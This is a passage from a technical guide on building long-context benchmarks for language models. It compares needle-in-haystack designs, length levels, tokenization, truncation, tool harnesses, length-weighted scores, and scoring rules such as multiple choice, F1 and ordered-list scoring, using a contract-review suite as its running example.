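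Control of this kind doesn't make a test realistic. Hsieh and colleagues recommend *RULER* as a convenient check of behaviour, but say it should not take precedence over more realistic tests. Artificial text can also produce errors that are artefacts of the test. On the common-words task at 128K tokens, more than 80% of Yi-34B's output was copied from the worked example in the prompt.

Another weakness is that an inserted fact may be easy to spot. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024), which tests models on claims written by readers of whole books, objects that a needle is unrelated to the text around it. For example, a sentence about a magic number stands out in an essay about startups. Later designs address this by changing either the needle or the haystack.

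### NoLiMa: removing the shared words

In an ordinary needle test, the question and the needle share words, so a model can find the needle by matching them. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) uses needles that share almost no words with their questions. For example, the needle might be a sentence about a character who lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question might be which character has been to Dresden. To answer, the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden.

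The haystack consists of book snippets of under 250 tokens each, joined in random order. The text is ordinary prose that changes subject often, so a sudden change doesn't reveal the needle. The team filtered out material that might mislead the model or provide another answer. They combined 58 question-needle pairs with five haystacks and 26 positions, giving 7,540 tests at each length. Adding one sentence that mentioned the question's key term without answering it made the task considerably harder.

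*NoLiMa* and *RULER* can give very different impressions of the same model. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) includes results for two small open models on NoLiMa and on QA-1, a question-answering task from RULER:

| Model | Test | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | QA-1 | 86.4 | 82.4 | 80.8 | 77.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | NoLiMa | 36.7 | 32.9 | 27.2 | 17.2 |
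| Qwen3-4B | QA-1 | 85.2 | 80.0 | 77.0 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | NoLiMa | 30.6 | 19.4 | 10.3 | 4.0 |

Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B each lose about 11% of their initial score on QA-1 as the context grows from 4K to 32K tokens. On NoLiMa, Qwen2.5-7B loses 53% and Qwen3-4B loses 87%. The effect of length depends on how hard the evidence is to recognise, so neither test gives its true size.

The low NoLiMa scores at 4K also show a drawback of the design. A model that doesn't know where the opera house is will fail at any length, so designers need the model's score on very short inputs for comparison.

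*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) adapts NoLiMa to separate a model's use of the input from its prior knowledge. Some inputs contain a second needle that either agrees with world knowledge or contradicts it. The model must also cite the needles that support its answer. The haystacks range from 10,000 to 1,000,000 characters, with three random books for each length. Lengths are in characters because token counts depend on the model.

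### LongBioBench: a haystack of the same kind

Yang and colleagues took the other approach and made the haystack resemble the needle. Their benchmark, LongBioBench, consists of short biographies of invented people. The program works like this:

1. Create full names from lists of 100 first, 100 middle and 100 last names.
2. Give each person a birth date, birthplace, hobby, university, subject and city of work.
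3. Put each fact into a sentence template. In the standard version, all biographies use the same templates, and the six sentences come to about 105 tokens.
4. Join biographies until the text is nearly long enough.
5. Insert the biography that contains the answer at a chosen position.

A 128K input contains biographies of about 1,250 people. The simplest task is to find one fact about one person. Other versions paraphrase the sentences or rewrite the biographies in the first person, so that each name appears only once. The designer can also set the distractor density, the proportion of other biographies that include the same type of fact. At a fixed input length, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M scored lower as this density increased.

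To test how much a matching haystack matters, Yang and colleagues put the same target biographies into essays and ran the model again. On the standard task, the model scored 7.9 percentage points lower when the haystack was made of biographies than when it was made of essays. On harder tasks, which required more facts, the gaps were 28.3 and 88.9 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that models use the mismatch between needle and essay as a shortcut.

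That is plausible, but the comparison changes two things at once. The essays differ from the biographies in style, and they contain no other people's hobbies or birthplaces for the model to confuse with the right ones. A haystack of unrelated documents about other invented people would help separate these effects.

The type of fact also affects accuracy. Some models, including Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, were most accurate when the answer was a birth date. Needle tests that hide only numbers may therefore overestimate how well such models find other information.

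In one LongBioBench task, the model has to find any two people with a given age difference, so longer inputs contain more right answers. A 2K-token input has about 13 people and 78 possible pairs, while a 128K-token input has about 1,350 people and more than 900,000 pairs. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this could make the task easier, although no model exceeded 30% at 128K.

LongBioBench is more natural than a list of random words, but its biographies are independent of one another, except in a task where one person's fact refers to another's. Like joined news articles, it therefore does little to test whether a model can follow an argument or a plot.

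### PredicateLongBench: harder searches

*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH* (Jain and Velingker, 2026) uses simple searches that a short program could do perfectly, and makes them harder in controlled ways. There is no attempt to make the generated text natural. In the main task, the model receives a list of words and has to find five consecutive words in alphabetical order.

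The synthetic version uses about 26,000 random eight-letter strings, or roughly 128K tokens. Five random words have a 1 in 120 chance of being in order, so such a list would contain about 200 correct sequences by chance. The program inserts one sequence as the answer and breaks up all the others by swapping words.

The second version takes its words from real documents in *LongBench v2*, in their original order. The answer is the longest alphabetical sequence already in the document, and this sequence is six to ten words long. Jain and Velingker discard documents with HTML code, very long sorted lists or other features that would give the answer away. The inputs contain up to 365K tokens.

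They then add eight decoys, which are sequences in the right order except for two swapped words. The decoys are either scattered through the text or close to the answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from three models at their high reasoning settings, with output limited to 16K tokens:

| Text | Decoys | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings | None | 97 | 62 | 43 |
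| Random strings | Scattered | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Random strings | Near the answer | 98 | 70 | 64 |
| Real documents | None | 61 | 36 | 6 |
| Real documents | Scattered | 49 | 36 | 11 |
| Real documents | Near the answer | 93 | 68 | 56 |

Jain and Velingker conclude that scattered decoys are much harder than clustered ones, and suggest that a cluster helps the model find where to look. This would explain why, in real documents, models score far higher with clustered decoys than with none. The decoys consist of words chosen at random from the document, so they interrupt its sentences. A group of interruptions would mark the right area, much as an unrelated needle stands out in an essay.

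The fall from 97% to 1% on random strings is harder to explain. A list of 26,000 words already contains, by chance, at least 400 five-word sequences that are in order except for one swapped pair, so adding eight more should make little difference. This suggests that something else changed between the two versions, and other researchers should reproduce the result before designers rely on it.

Lists with the same number of tokens can require different amounts of searching. In another experiment, Jain and Velingker shortened the words so that about 60,000 fitted into the same 128K tokens. With up to 128K tokens of output, GPT-5.4's score fell from 92% on the original list to 10% on the new one. With a 16K limit, it had scored 62% on the original list. Models failed mainly because they ran out of output, so these scores partly measure how many output tokens a model has to work through the list.

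### Sources for the contract suite

Real contracts should supply most of the items in the contract suite, because the claim is about contracts. To estimate the effect of length, the designer could add a padded set:

1. Choose real contracts of about 10,000 tokens, and write questions that name the parties.
2. Surround each contract with other complete contracts of the same type, between different parties, until the input reaches 70,000 tokens.
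3. Place the target contract near the beginning, the middle and the end in turn.
4. Check that none of the added contracts provides another answer.

It is important to add complete contracts. A loose clause would seem to belong to the target contract and could change the correct answer.

Padding a contract with other contracts gives the same question a short and a long version with identical evidence, and the padding is realistic enough to confuse a model that only matches words. These items test whether a model can find the right contract and ignore the others. To test whether it can apply a definition on page 2 to a clause 60,000 tokens later, the designer still needs contracts that are long before any padding is added.

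## Setting input lengths

The contract suite uses real contracts at their natural lengths to estimate how well a model would do on the documents people have, and contracts padded to fixed lengths to measure how performance changes as the input grows. A single sample of documents rarely serves both purposes well, because most collections contain few very long documents.

Bai and colleagues sampled *LongBench* at random, which keeps the natural mix of lengths. They also drew a second sample, LongBench-E, that spreads lengths evenly, aiming for about 100 items from each of 13 datasets in each length band: under 4,000 words, 4,000 to 8,000, and over 8,000.

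Two datasets had few items in the top length band, over 8,000 words. Qasper, which has questions on scientific papers, had only 24, and MultiFieldQA, which covers reports, legal documents and articles, had 13. Those 13 are about 1% of the items in the band, but they determine a twelfth of its average score, because the team averages by dataset and category. GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k scored 57.4, 43.0 and 61.8 on MultiFieldQA across the three bands, from shortest to longest. If it had scored 43.0 in the top band, its average there would have been 40.8 instead of 42.4. ChatGLM2-6B-32k also improved sharply on the same 13 items, so they were probably easier than the shorter ones.

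Some tasks get easier with length because the added text contains useful information. In a question-classification task, longer inputs contain more labelled examples, and GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k's score rose from 57.7 to 75.3 as length increased. Its score fell from 99.0 to 66.7 when it had to match a summary to one of many passages, so averaging the two trends would obscure how length affects each task.

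### Fixed length levels

A length level is one of a fixed set of input lengths at which a task runs. Yuan, Ning and colleagues (2024), in *LV-Eval*, use five levels, from 16k to 256k words, and ask the same questions at every level. For most datasets, they pad the supporting documents with unrelated ones from the same source until the text reaches the required length. This gives 1,729 test cases at each level, or 8,645 in total. (Two of the eleven datasets repeat a single question 200 times, so there are only 1,331 different questions.)

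With this design, a change in score can't come from a different set of questions. The design also shows at which lengths one model overtakes another. Llama3-8B-1M scored lower than ChatGLM3-6B-32k at 16k words but higher on long inputs, where ChatGLM3-6B-32k could read only part of the text.

Yen and colleagues use five levels from 8K to 128K tokens, and change the length in different ways for different tasks. They add retrieved passages or labelled examples for some, but for questions and summaries on long documents they cut the end off the document. These methods can have opposite effects. The table shows the scores of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o:

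| Category | 8K | 128K |
|---|---|---|
| Re-ranking passages | 86.9 | 50.0 |
| Questions on long documents | 41.8 | 59.3 |
| Summaries | 28.3 | 43.2 |
| Average of all seven categories | 65.5 | 64.8 |

The model's average score barely changed with length because opposite trends offset each other. Re-ranking became much harder as the number of passages grew, while the other two tasks became easier because the longer versions restored text that the question or the reference summary depended on. Half of the novels in one of the question sets exceed 191K tokens, so an 8K input contains less than 5% of each. A rising score on such a task doesn't show that a model handles long texts better than short ones.

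Huang and colleagues use eight input lengths, doubling from 8K to 1M tokens. They vary the length by generating larger graphs for one task, adding labelled examples for another, and removing passages from a 1M-token collection for a third. Most components have about 100 items at each length. The code repository tasks start at 32K because the team found no sensible way to shrink a repository to 8K. Omitting a length is better than filling it with a different task. The mixed set of realistic questions keeps its original lengths.

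### What an average length hides

Many suites describe their input lengths with an average. In *L-Eval*, task averages range from about 3,900 to 62,335 tokens, and one document has 210,541. Although the mean of the 20 task averages is about 15,000 tokens, *L-Eval* lists six tasks whose average text is too long for a 16K window, and these tasks contain 36% of the questions. Questions on novels and other narratives make up only 8% of the questions but account for nearly a third of the tokens a model has to read.

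The average input length can be one that no item has. Yuan and colleagues report a mean input length of 102,380 words, although they have no level between 64k and 128k. Designers should publish the number of items at each level or, if the lengths are natural, the median, the maximum and a few percentiles.

### Words, characters and tokens

Words are easy to count and don't depend on a model, but written Chinese has no spaces between words, so bilingual suites usually count Chinese text in characters. The English items in *LongBench* average 6,711 words and the Chinese items 13,386 characters. Yuan and colleagues combine the two into one average of 9,486, which has no clear meaning because it mixes units.

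Whether a text fits in a model's context window depends on its length in tokens, which varies with the tokenizer. A 100,000-word document is 120,000 tokens long with a tokenizer that produces 1.2 tokens per word and 140,000 with one that produces 1.4, and only the first count fits a 128K window. A length of "128K tokens" is therefore ambiguous unless the designer names the tokenizer. An and colleagues and Yen and colleagues both specify Llama 2's.

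It is usually best to measure every length level with one tokenizer and give all models the same text. If the designer instead filled each model's input to 128K of its own tokens, a model whose tokenizer uses fewer tokens for the same text would have to process more text than the others.

Measuring length in words rather than tokens can change how a result is interpreted. Yuan and colleagues count 170,256 words in *L-Eval*'s longest text, with punctuation marks included, which works out to about 1.24 Llama 2 tokens per word. At that rate, an English input at their 128k-word level has roughly 158,000 tokens. They report that Llama-3.1-70B's performance drops sharply after the 64k level, although the model supports 128k tokens. Llama 3.1's tokenizer produces fewer tokens than Llama 2's, but many of the English inputs at the 128k level were probably still too long for the model. Some of the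 drop may therefore have occurred because text was cut from the inputs.

"K" can mean 1,000 or 1,024 tokens. Yen and colleagues use 1,024, so their 128K level is 131,072 tokens, about 3,000 more than 128,000. In many models the context window also has to hold the answer and any reasoning that comes before it, so a designer should leave room for both.

### When the input does not fit

If a text is too long for a model, the designer can leave the item out or cut the text. If the evidence is one short passage that could be anywhere in a text of L tokens, a window of M tokens keeps it with a probability of about M/L, whichever part the designer cuts. Yuan and colleagues use this ratio as a rough ceiling for scores. At their 256k level, a model with a 32k window should receive the evidence 12.5% of the time. If the answer depends on two passages in unrelated places, both remain about 1.6% of the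 time. If the task requires an exact count over the whole text, the model's answer will almost certainly be wrong.

ChatGLM3-6B-32k still scored 26.43 on one Chinese dataset at that level. Yuan and colleagues attribute the excess over 12.5% to their original metric, which counted matches on uninformative words. Under a stricter metric, the score fell to 8.38. The 12.5% is also approximate, because it divides a window measured in tokens by a text length measured in characters. One token can cover several Chinese characters, so the model may have seen more than an eighth of the text.

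In practice evidence isn't spread evenly, so it matters where a text is cut. Cutting the end removes the conclusion of a report or the last chapters of a novel. Cutting the middle, as Bai and colleagues do, keeps the first M/2 and last M/2 tokens, including any instruction or question there. A designer can also keep the instruction and question by cutting only the document, and whether to remove the middle then depends on where the evidence is.

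For the question about *The Hound of the Baskervilles*, the evidence runs from about word 36,000 to word 39,000 of a 59,000-word text. If the designer cuts the end of the text, the window needs room for 39,000 words. If the designer cuts the middle, half the window holds the start of the text and half holds the end. The second half must cover the last 23,000 words to include the evidence, so the window needs room for 46,000. For a question about the last chapter, cutting the middle would require a smaller window than cutting the end.

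Cutting the middle of a document can also mislead the model by joining two distant passages without marking the gap. In a contract, the start of a payment clause could run into the end of a termination clause. Shaham and colleagues avoid this kind of confusion by adding a notice where the text stops, such as "[The rest of the transcript is omitted]".

The notice lets a model recognise that it can't answer, but saying so may lower its score. In a sample of 200 questions about stories and film scripts, GPT-4 replied 30 times that the text didn't contain the answer, and Claude did so five times, although both had windows of about 8,000 tokens. The texts average 49,384 words, so the models usually received only about an eighth of them. Many of GPT-4's refusals were probably right, but they scored close to zero, while a lucky guess or a memory of the book could earn points. Similarly, if a task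 allows the answer "unanswerable" and the cut has removed the evidence, the answer key marks that answer wrong even though it is correct for the text the model received.

How much truncation lowers scores also depends on the task. When Shaham and colleagues raised Claude's input limit from 4,096 to 8,000 tokens, its score for putting chapter summaries in order rose from 37.6 to 47.4. Its score for estimating the percentage of positive hotel reviews rose only from 61.1 to 61.6, presumably because half the reviews are enough for a fair estimate.

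Huang and colleagues treat the score on a truncated item as a measure of what the model can do within its limits. This is reasonable for a buyer, who has to work within those limits, but less helpful for explaining why a model failed. Between 128K and 256K, Claude-Opus-4.5's score fell from 66.4 to 54.4 and GLM-4.7's from 30.1 to 7.0. The team acknowledges that drops in this range can reflect both poor use of long text and inputs that exceed the window. A second score, using only the items that fit, would help separate these causes.

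### Reading with tools instead of one prompt

A model can also read a long text through a harness, without having all of it in the prompt. A harness is software that manages a model's tools, its context and repeated calls to it. *LongHarness Bench* (Pham, Nguyen et al., 2026) compared four harnesses with direct reading. OpenCode and mini-swe-agent give the model files and a command line. RLM splits the text and passes the pieces to further model calls. ReAct, as set up in this study, lets the model search the text by meaning.

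The benchmark, released in September 2026, has four tasks:

- **People:** find the five people out of 160 who meet every condition in a query, from about 120K tokens of documents.
- **Memos:** find the 15 memos out of 700 that contradict facts established by other memos.
- **Tracing:** follow an eight-step calculation through 320 shuffled records of earlier computations.
- **Programs:** find all the pairs of programs that do the same thing among 200, in about 100K tokens of code.

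An answer has to be completely right to count, and each system may use up to three million tokens per item. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with GPT-5.6-sol, the strongest of the five models tested:

| System | People | Memos | Tracing | Programs | Average | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reading | 58 | 44 | 94 | 44 | 60.0 | $0.82 |
| mini-swe-agent | 42 | 100 | 88 | 42 | 68.0 | $0.82 |
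| RLM | 44 | 92 | 76 | 2 | 53.5 | $4.30 |
| ReAct | 32 | 6 | 82 | 52 | 43.0 | $1.93 |
| OpenCode | 56 | 10 | 96 | 0 | 40.5 | $2.90 |

The memo task shows why access to tools alone is a poor predictor of performance. With mini-swe-agent, the model collected the facts in a table and wrote a short program to check them against each other. With OpenCode, which offers similar tools, it often reread the memos or checked overlapping groups of them in separate calls. Weaker models gained more from a good harness. GLM-5.3, for example, scored 9.5% with direct reading and 42.5% with mini-swe-agent.

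When a model uses a harness, the length of an item no longer determines how much the model reads. On the tracing task, direct reading used 0.121 million input tokens per item and got 94% correct, while OpenCode used 1.29 million and got 96%. Items of similar length can also require different amounts of work. Mini-swe-agent cost about four times as much per item on these tasks as on 128K-token items from Oolong's synthetic half. On those Oolong items, all four harnesses beat direct reading, with 70% to 86% correct against 64%, though Bertsch and colleagues had found that a simple search tool made GPT-5 worse on Oolong's transcripts. A suite that allows tools should therefore report item length, the harness and the total tokens processed.

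### The area under the length curve

Scores at eight levels form a curve, and many readers want one number. Huang and colleagues use the average height of the curve, which they call the AUC, for "area under the curve". If $s(\ell_i)$ is the score at length $\ell_i$, and the levels run from $\ell_0$ to $\ell_n$, then

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{\ell_n-\ell_0}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}(\ell_{i+1}-\ell_i)\,\frac{s(\ell_i)+s(\ell_{i+1})}{2}$$

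For each pair of neighbouring levels, the formula takes the mean of the two scores and multiplies it by the number of tokens between the levels. It then adds up the results and divides the total by the number of tokens between the lowest and highest levels.

Suppose model A scores 90 at every level up to 128K, then 60 at 256K, 30 at 512K and 10 at 1M. Lengths in the table are in thousands of tokens, with 1M as 1,024K:

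| Interval | Width | Mean score | Width × score | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8K–16K | 8 | 90 | 720 | 0.8% |
| 16K–32K | 16 | 90 | 1,440 | 1.6% |
| 32K–64K | 32 | 90 | 2,880 | 3.1% |
| 64K–128K | 64 | 90 | 5,760 | 6.3% |
| 128K–256K | 128 | 75 | 9,600 | 12.6% |
| 256K–512K | 256 | 45 | 11,520 | 25.2% |
| 512K–1M | 512 | 20 | 10,240 | 50.4% |
| Total | 1,016 | | 42,160 | 100% |

Model A's AUC is 42,160 / 1,016, or 41.5, far below the 70.0 of model B, which scores 70 at every length. If each doubling of length counted equally, model A would get 71.4 and win narrowly. Model A leads by 20 points at lengths up to 128K.

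The last interval gets about half the weight because the input length doubles at each level, making that interval about as long as all the earlier ones combined. The scores at 512K and 1M together determine 63% of the result, while the five scores from 8K to 128K determine 18%.

Huang and colleagues want long inputs to dominate the score because they consider degradation there the most consequential. This suits a developer working on million-token models. But the formula treats a user's inputs as equally likely to have any length from 8K to 1M tokens, so that about half exceed 500,000, and few people have such a workload. A lawyer whose longest contract is 70,000 tokens would get a score based almost entirely on inputs longer than any they use.

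The team tested two other weightings, one of which favours shorter lengths, and no model moved by more than one place. This is less reassuring than it seems, because the alternative weights multiply the interval widths instead of replacing them. Even in the scheme that favours short inputs, the range above 128K keeps roughly three quarters of the weight.

### How a longer range changed the ranking

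Huang and colleagues also publish a ranking that stops at 128K, which allows a better test of whether the range of input lengths matters. When they extended the range to 1M, 20 of the 26 models changed position, seven of them by two or more places. Claude-Opus-4.6 replaced Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview in first place, and Qwen3.5-397B without reasoning climbed from 16th to 12th.

Many of the small changes in rank mean little. The four models ranked 12th to 15th on inputs up to 128K were within 0.6 points of one another, with margins of error of about 1.5 points each, so they could easily have swapped places by chance. GPT-5.2's fall from fourth to eighth is much clearer, because it went from 1.8 points ahead of Gemini-3-Flash-Preview in the shorter range to 4.9 points behind it in the longer one.

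Models lost 24.3% of their overall score on average, with losses ranging from 8.5% for Claude-Opus-4.6 to 60.5% for GLM-4.7. These figures understate the effect of length because the overall score is a harmonic mean of three parts, one of which, the mixed set, is the same in both length ranges. GPT-5.2, for example, lost 15.5 points overall but 29.3 points on the basic operations.

The two rankings are very similar overall, with a rank correlation of 0.976, where 1 means identical order. The 128K ranking is therefore good enough for a first selection of models, but it is a poor basis for choosing between two close candidates for million-token work. This limitation matters because designers will be tempted to skip the 1M level, which alone uses about 45% of the tokens in a full run.

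### Lengths for the contract suite

The real contracts can keep their natural lengths, as long as the designer publishes the distribution. For the padded set, levels of 10K, 20K, 40K and 70K tokens, measured with one named tokenizer, would be enough to test the claim, with the same questions at each level. Models need a context window that fits 70K tokens plus the question and the answer. If a model's window is smaller, its results on truncated contracts belong in a separate table.

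The designer can then weight the levels by how often the lawyers see contracts of each length. Suppose that 60% of their contracts are near 10K tokens, 25% near 20K, 10% near 40K and 5% near 70K, and that a model scores 92, 88, 80 and 64 at those levels. Its weighted score is 88.4, while the area formula would give 79.0. The weighted score is the better estimate of how the model would do on a typical contract. The designer should still report the score of 64 near 70K alongside it, because the longest contracts may also be the ones where a mistake does the most harm.

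## Choosing the answer format and the scoring rule

A score of 64 on contracts near 70K tokens is hard to interpret without knowing the answer format. A model could get 50 by guessing on true-or-false questions, but close to 0 if it has to give a clause number. The scoring rule matters too, because some rules give partial credit to wrong answers and others give no credit to right answers in an unexpected form.

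| Format | Common scoring rule | Score from guessing | Errors the score can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, four options | Share of correct letters | 25 | Lucky guesses, and answers a model can recognise but not produce |
| True or false | Share of correct labels | 50 | Lucky guesses, and correct labels reached for a wrong reason |
| Short answer | Exact match or word overlap | 2.1 | Wrong answers that share words with the right one |
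| Ordered list | Share of pairs in the right order | 50 | Many small misplacements |
| Percentage | Closeness to the true value | 45.0 | Mistakes that cancel out |
| Summary | Word overlap, similarity or a model judge | 6.7 to 22.6 | False statements in the right vocabulary |

The table's figures for short answers, percentages and summaries come from simple baselines that Shaham and colleagues ran on *ZeroSCROLLS*. For NarrativeQA, the baseline answered with a random four-word span from the text. For summaries, it copied a random passage, and the figures are the resulting word-overlap scores.

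### Multiple choice

All 503 questions in *LongBench v2* have four options and one correct answer, so they can be scored by checking the chosen letter. This avoids word-overlap scores, which Bai and colleagues considered unreliable, and model judges, which they said can be expensive and biased.

The drawback is that guesses inflate the scores. A model that knows a third of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 50%. An uneven answer key can help a guesser further. In *LongBench v2*, C is correct for about 30% of the questions and A for about 19%, so always answering C would score about as well as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did when it answered directly (30.0%).

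Scores can also fall below the 25% guessing rate. Mistral-Large-Instruct-2407 got 19.5% on the medium-length questions when it answered directly, but 31.2% when it reasoned first. Chance or responses with no valid letter could explain the low score. Bai and colleagues therefore publish a second set of results that credits each invalid response with 25%. The same credit would change their comparison with people, who scored 53.7%. People were allowed to reply "I don't know" after 15 minutes and did so on 8% of the questions. Crediting those replies would raise the human score to about 55.7% and cut o1-preview's lead from 4 points to 2, unless that model also gave invalid responses.

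Using a single format also changes or excludes some tasks. *LongBench v2* tests whether a model can learn to translate a language from a vocabulary book, but the model only has to pick a translation, not write one. The suite has no summarization tasks.

### Several correct options

An and colleagues made guessing harder in their Coursera task, which asks about the subtitles of online lectures. A question can have several correct options, and the model has to select all of them. With four options there are 15 possible answers, so a random guess is right 6.7% of the time.

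Partial credit reduces this advantage. A model that misses a correct option receives a quarter of the points. If this applies to any incomplete answer without a wrong letter, and the correct answer is ABC, a random choice earns 16.7% on average, still less than the 25% for an ordinary four-option question.

The format also shows whether a model knows all of an answer or only part of it. An and colleagues say that it is more challenging than questions with one correct option, but their results support this only in part:

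| Model | Coursera | QuALITY | TOEFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-32k | 75.58 | 82.17 | 84.38 |
| Claude-1.3-100k | 60.03 | 73.76 | 83.64 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k | 63.51 | 61.38 | 78.43 |
| Llama-1-7B | 13.37 | 21.78 | 30.85 |

All four models scored lower on Coursera than on the TOEFL lectures, but GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k did slightly better on Coursera than on QuALITY. The documents and questions also differ between the tasks, so the table can't isolate the effect of the format.

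The multiple-choice format also doesn't prevent a model from using common sense. For example, one question asks how to adapt to a new team's communication expectations. Most people could answer it correctly without the lecture, because three options are sensible, such as learning the style the team prefers, and the fourth is to ignore the team's preferences.

### Do options give too much away?

Multiple-choice questions give the model a set of possible answers that includes the correct one, which real users rarely do. Someone who asks why a company's profits fell wants the model to find the reason. If the options are a strike, a lawsuit, a currency loss and a factory fire, the model can look for each one in turn. When Bai and colleagues tested a search system on their questions, they combined each question and its options into one search query, so the wording of the correct answer could help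 the system find the right passage.

Options can also reveal what kind of answer the question writer wants, and a model may be able to reject some without reading the document. GPT-4o scored 33.1% on *LongBench v2* without the documents, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Memory of the texts may explain part of the difference, but hints in the options could also contribute.

However, well-chosen wrong options can make a question harder, as in the QuALITY question about the alien's expression. Options can also make an ambiguous question precise. People who could search the documents got only about half of the *LongBench v2* questions right with 15 minutes for each, so multiple-choice questions aren't necessarily easy.

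The objection is strongest when a designer wants to predict how useful a model will be, because recognising an answer is only part of a user's task. It matters less for comparing models, since they all see the same options, but some models may use hints in the options better than others. A designer can check for this by running a sample of questions with and without options and having people grade the free answers. If the models' order changes, the multiple-choice ranking is a poor guide to how well they would answer real users.

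### True or false

True-or-false questions are easy to write and score, but guessing gets half of them right on average. They can also reward a model for the wrong reason. In their science-fiction task, An and colleagues found that open-source models often hallucinated, which raised their scores because most of the correct answers contradicted real science.

They responded by asking each question twice, once about whether a statement is true in the story and once about whether it is true in reality. For "We cannot get to the centre of the Earth", the answers are "false" and "true". The final score is the average over both versions.

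If the two answers always differ, a model scores 50 whether it relies only on the story, relies only on its training, or always replies "false". This removes the reward for making things up, but the gap between a poor model's score and a good one's is still small. GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k scored 64.84, the same as three small open models, although it had beaten them by 21 to 28 points on QuALITY.

A stricter rule would give credit only if the model gets both versions right. Random guessing would then score 25, and each of the three fixed strategies would score zero.

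### Short answers: exact match and F1

Exact match gives one point if the answer is the same as the reference and zero otherwise, usually after a program has removed differences in capitalization and punctuation. Substring match gives the point if the reference appears anywhere in the response. Yen and colleagues use substring match for questions on retrieved passages.

F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Precision P is the share of the answer's words that are in the reference, and recall R is the share of the reference's words that are in the answer. The score is their harmonic mean:

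$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose a question asks how long a tenant has to correct a breach, and the reference answer is "thirty days":

| Answer | Correct? | Exact match | Substring match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirty days. | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Tenant gets thirty days | Yes | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 30 days | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Sixty days | No | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Thirty days, maybe sixty | Unclear | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |

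If the reference answer is "thirty days" and a model answers "Tenant gets thirty days", two of the model's four words match, so precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67. F1 gives "30 days" and "sixty days" the same score, although only the first is correct. Substring match gives full marks to a model that hedges by answering "thirty days or sixty days".

Designers can reduce these errors by listing several acceptable answers. Shaham and colleagues score each answer by its highest F1 against any of the question's reference answers. Even so, when they compared people's answers with one another, the F1 was only 67.7 on questions about scientific papers and 58.2 on NarrativeQA. A model that answered as well as a person would probably score similarly, so 100 is not a realistic ceiling.

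F1 can also reverse the order of two models. On the scientific papers, GPT-4 scored 50.7 and Flan-UL2, a smaller open model, scored 56.9, but GPT-4 led by 89.2 to 75.6 on the multiple-choice questions in QuALITY. The tasks test different things, but GPT-4 tended to answer in full sentences, which probably lowered its F1. An F1 score can also be too high. Yuan and colleagues found that matches on uninformative words raised one model's score above the expected maximum.

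For NarrativeQA, Yen and colleagues replaced F1 with a model judge. GPT-4o receives the question, the reference answer and the response, and gives 0 for a wrong answer, 1 for a partly correct one, 2 for a correct but not fully relevant one, and 3 for a correct and relevant one. It also gives 0 or 1 for fluency. The final score is the product of the correctness and fluency scores, rescaled to 100, so a fluent, partly correct answer gets 33.

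F1 works better when the answer is a set of items with fixed names. Chen and colleagues use it for tasks such as finding contradictory passages. For example, if clauses 4.2, 9.1 and 12.3 of a contract conflict and a model lists 4.2, 9.1, 7.5 and 8.8, its precision is 2/4, its recall is 2/3 and its F1 is 0.57. Listing all 100 clauses of the contract would give perfect recall but an F1 of only 0.06.

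### Ordered lists

Shaham and colleagues score the task of putting chapter summaries in order by the percentage of chapter pairs that the model puts in the right order. With n chapters there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If the right order is 1, 2, 3, 4 and the model answers 2, 1, 3, 4, five of the six pairs are right and the score is 83.3. A random order scores 50 on average, and a reversed list scores zero.

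This rule is more informative than exact match, which would give zero for a single mistake in a list of 15 chapters. But it can hide many small errors. If a model swaps seven pairs of neighbouring chapters in that list, only one chapter is in its correct position, but the score is still 93.3. If the model only moves the last chapter to the front, the score is 86.7.

A list that omits or repeats a chapter scores zero, however good the rest is. Flan-T5 scored 16.4 on this task, far below the 50 expected from a random order, so most of its responses must have been invalid. If its valid lists were no better than random, only about a third of its responses were valid. A designer should report the share of valid responses separately, because a low score could otherwise look like poor understanding of the plot.

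Pair counting treats all positions alike, which doesn't suit search results, where the top few matter most. For re-ranking, Yen and colleagues use NDCG@10, which scores the first ten results. It divides each passage's relevance by log₂(position + 1), sums these values and divides the sum by the highest possible sum. If three passages have relevance 2, 1 and 0, swapping the top two gives a score of 0.86, and reversing the whole list still gives 0.62.

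### Numbers

Exact match is harsh on estimates. If 60% of a set of hotel reviews are positive, an answer of 58% shows much better reading than an answer of 10%, but both would score zero. Shaham and colleagues therefore use this score for their hotel task, where p is the true share and p̂ is the model's answer, both written as fractions:

$$\mathrm{ES}(p,\hat p)=2^{-10\,|p-\hat p|}$$

The score halves for every 10 percentage points of error. If the true value is 60%, an answer of 60% scores 100, 55% scores 70.7, 50% scores 50 and 40% scores 25. Each set has 50 reviews, so misjudging one shifts the answer by 2 percentage points and lowers a perfect score to 87.1.

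Always answering 50% scored 45.0 on average. Three of the seven general-purpose models scored lower than this even with access to the reviews, and a fourth scored less than 4 points higher. The designer could lower this baseline by choosing hotels with a wider range of ratings or by making the score fall faster as the error grows.

Mistakes can also cancel out. A model that classifies five positive reviews as negative and five negative ones as positive will still report the right percentage. Asking it to list the negative reviews as well would expose these errors.

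The program that extracts the answer can also cause scoring errors. It uses the first percentage in the response, so if 70% of the reviews are positive and a model writes "30% are negative, so 70% are positive", the program takes 30% as the answer and the score is 6.3. It also gives zero to any response without a percentage.

### Summaries and ROUGE

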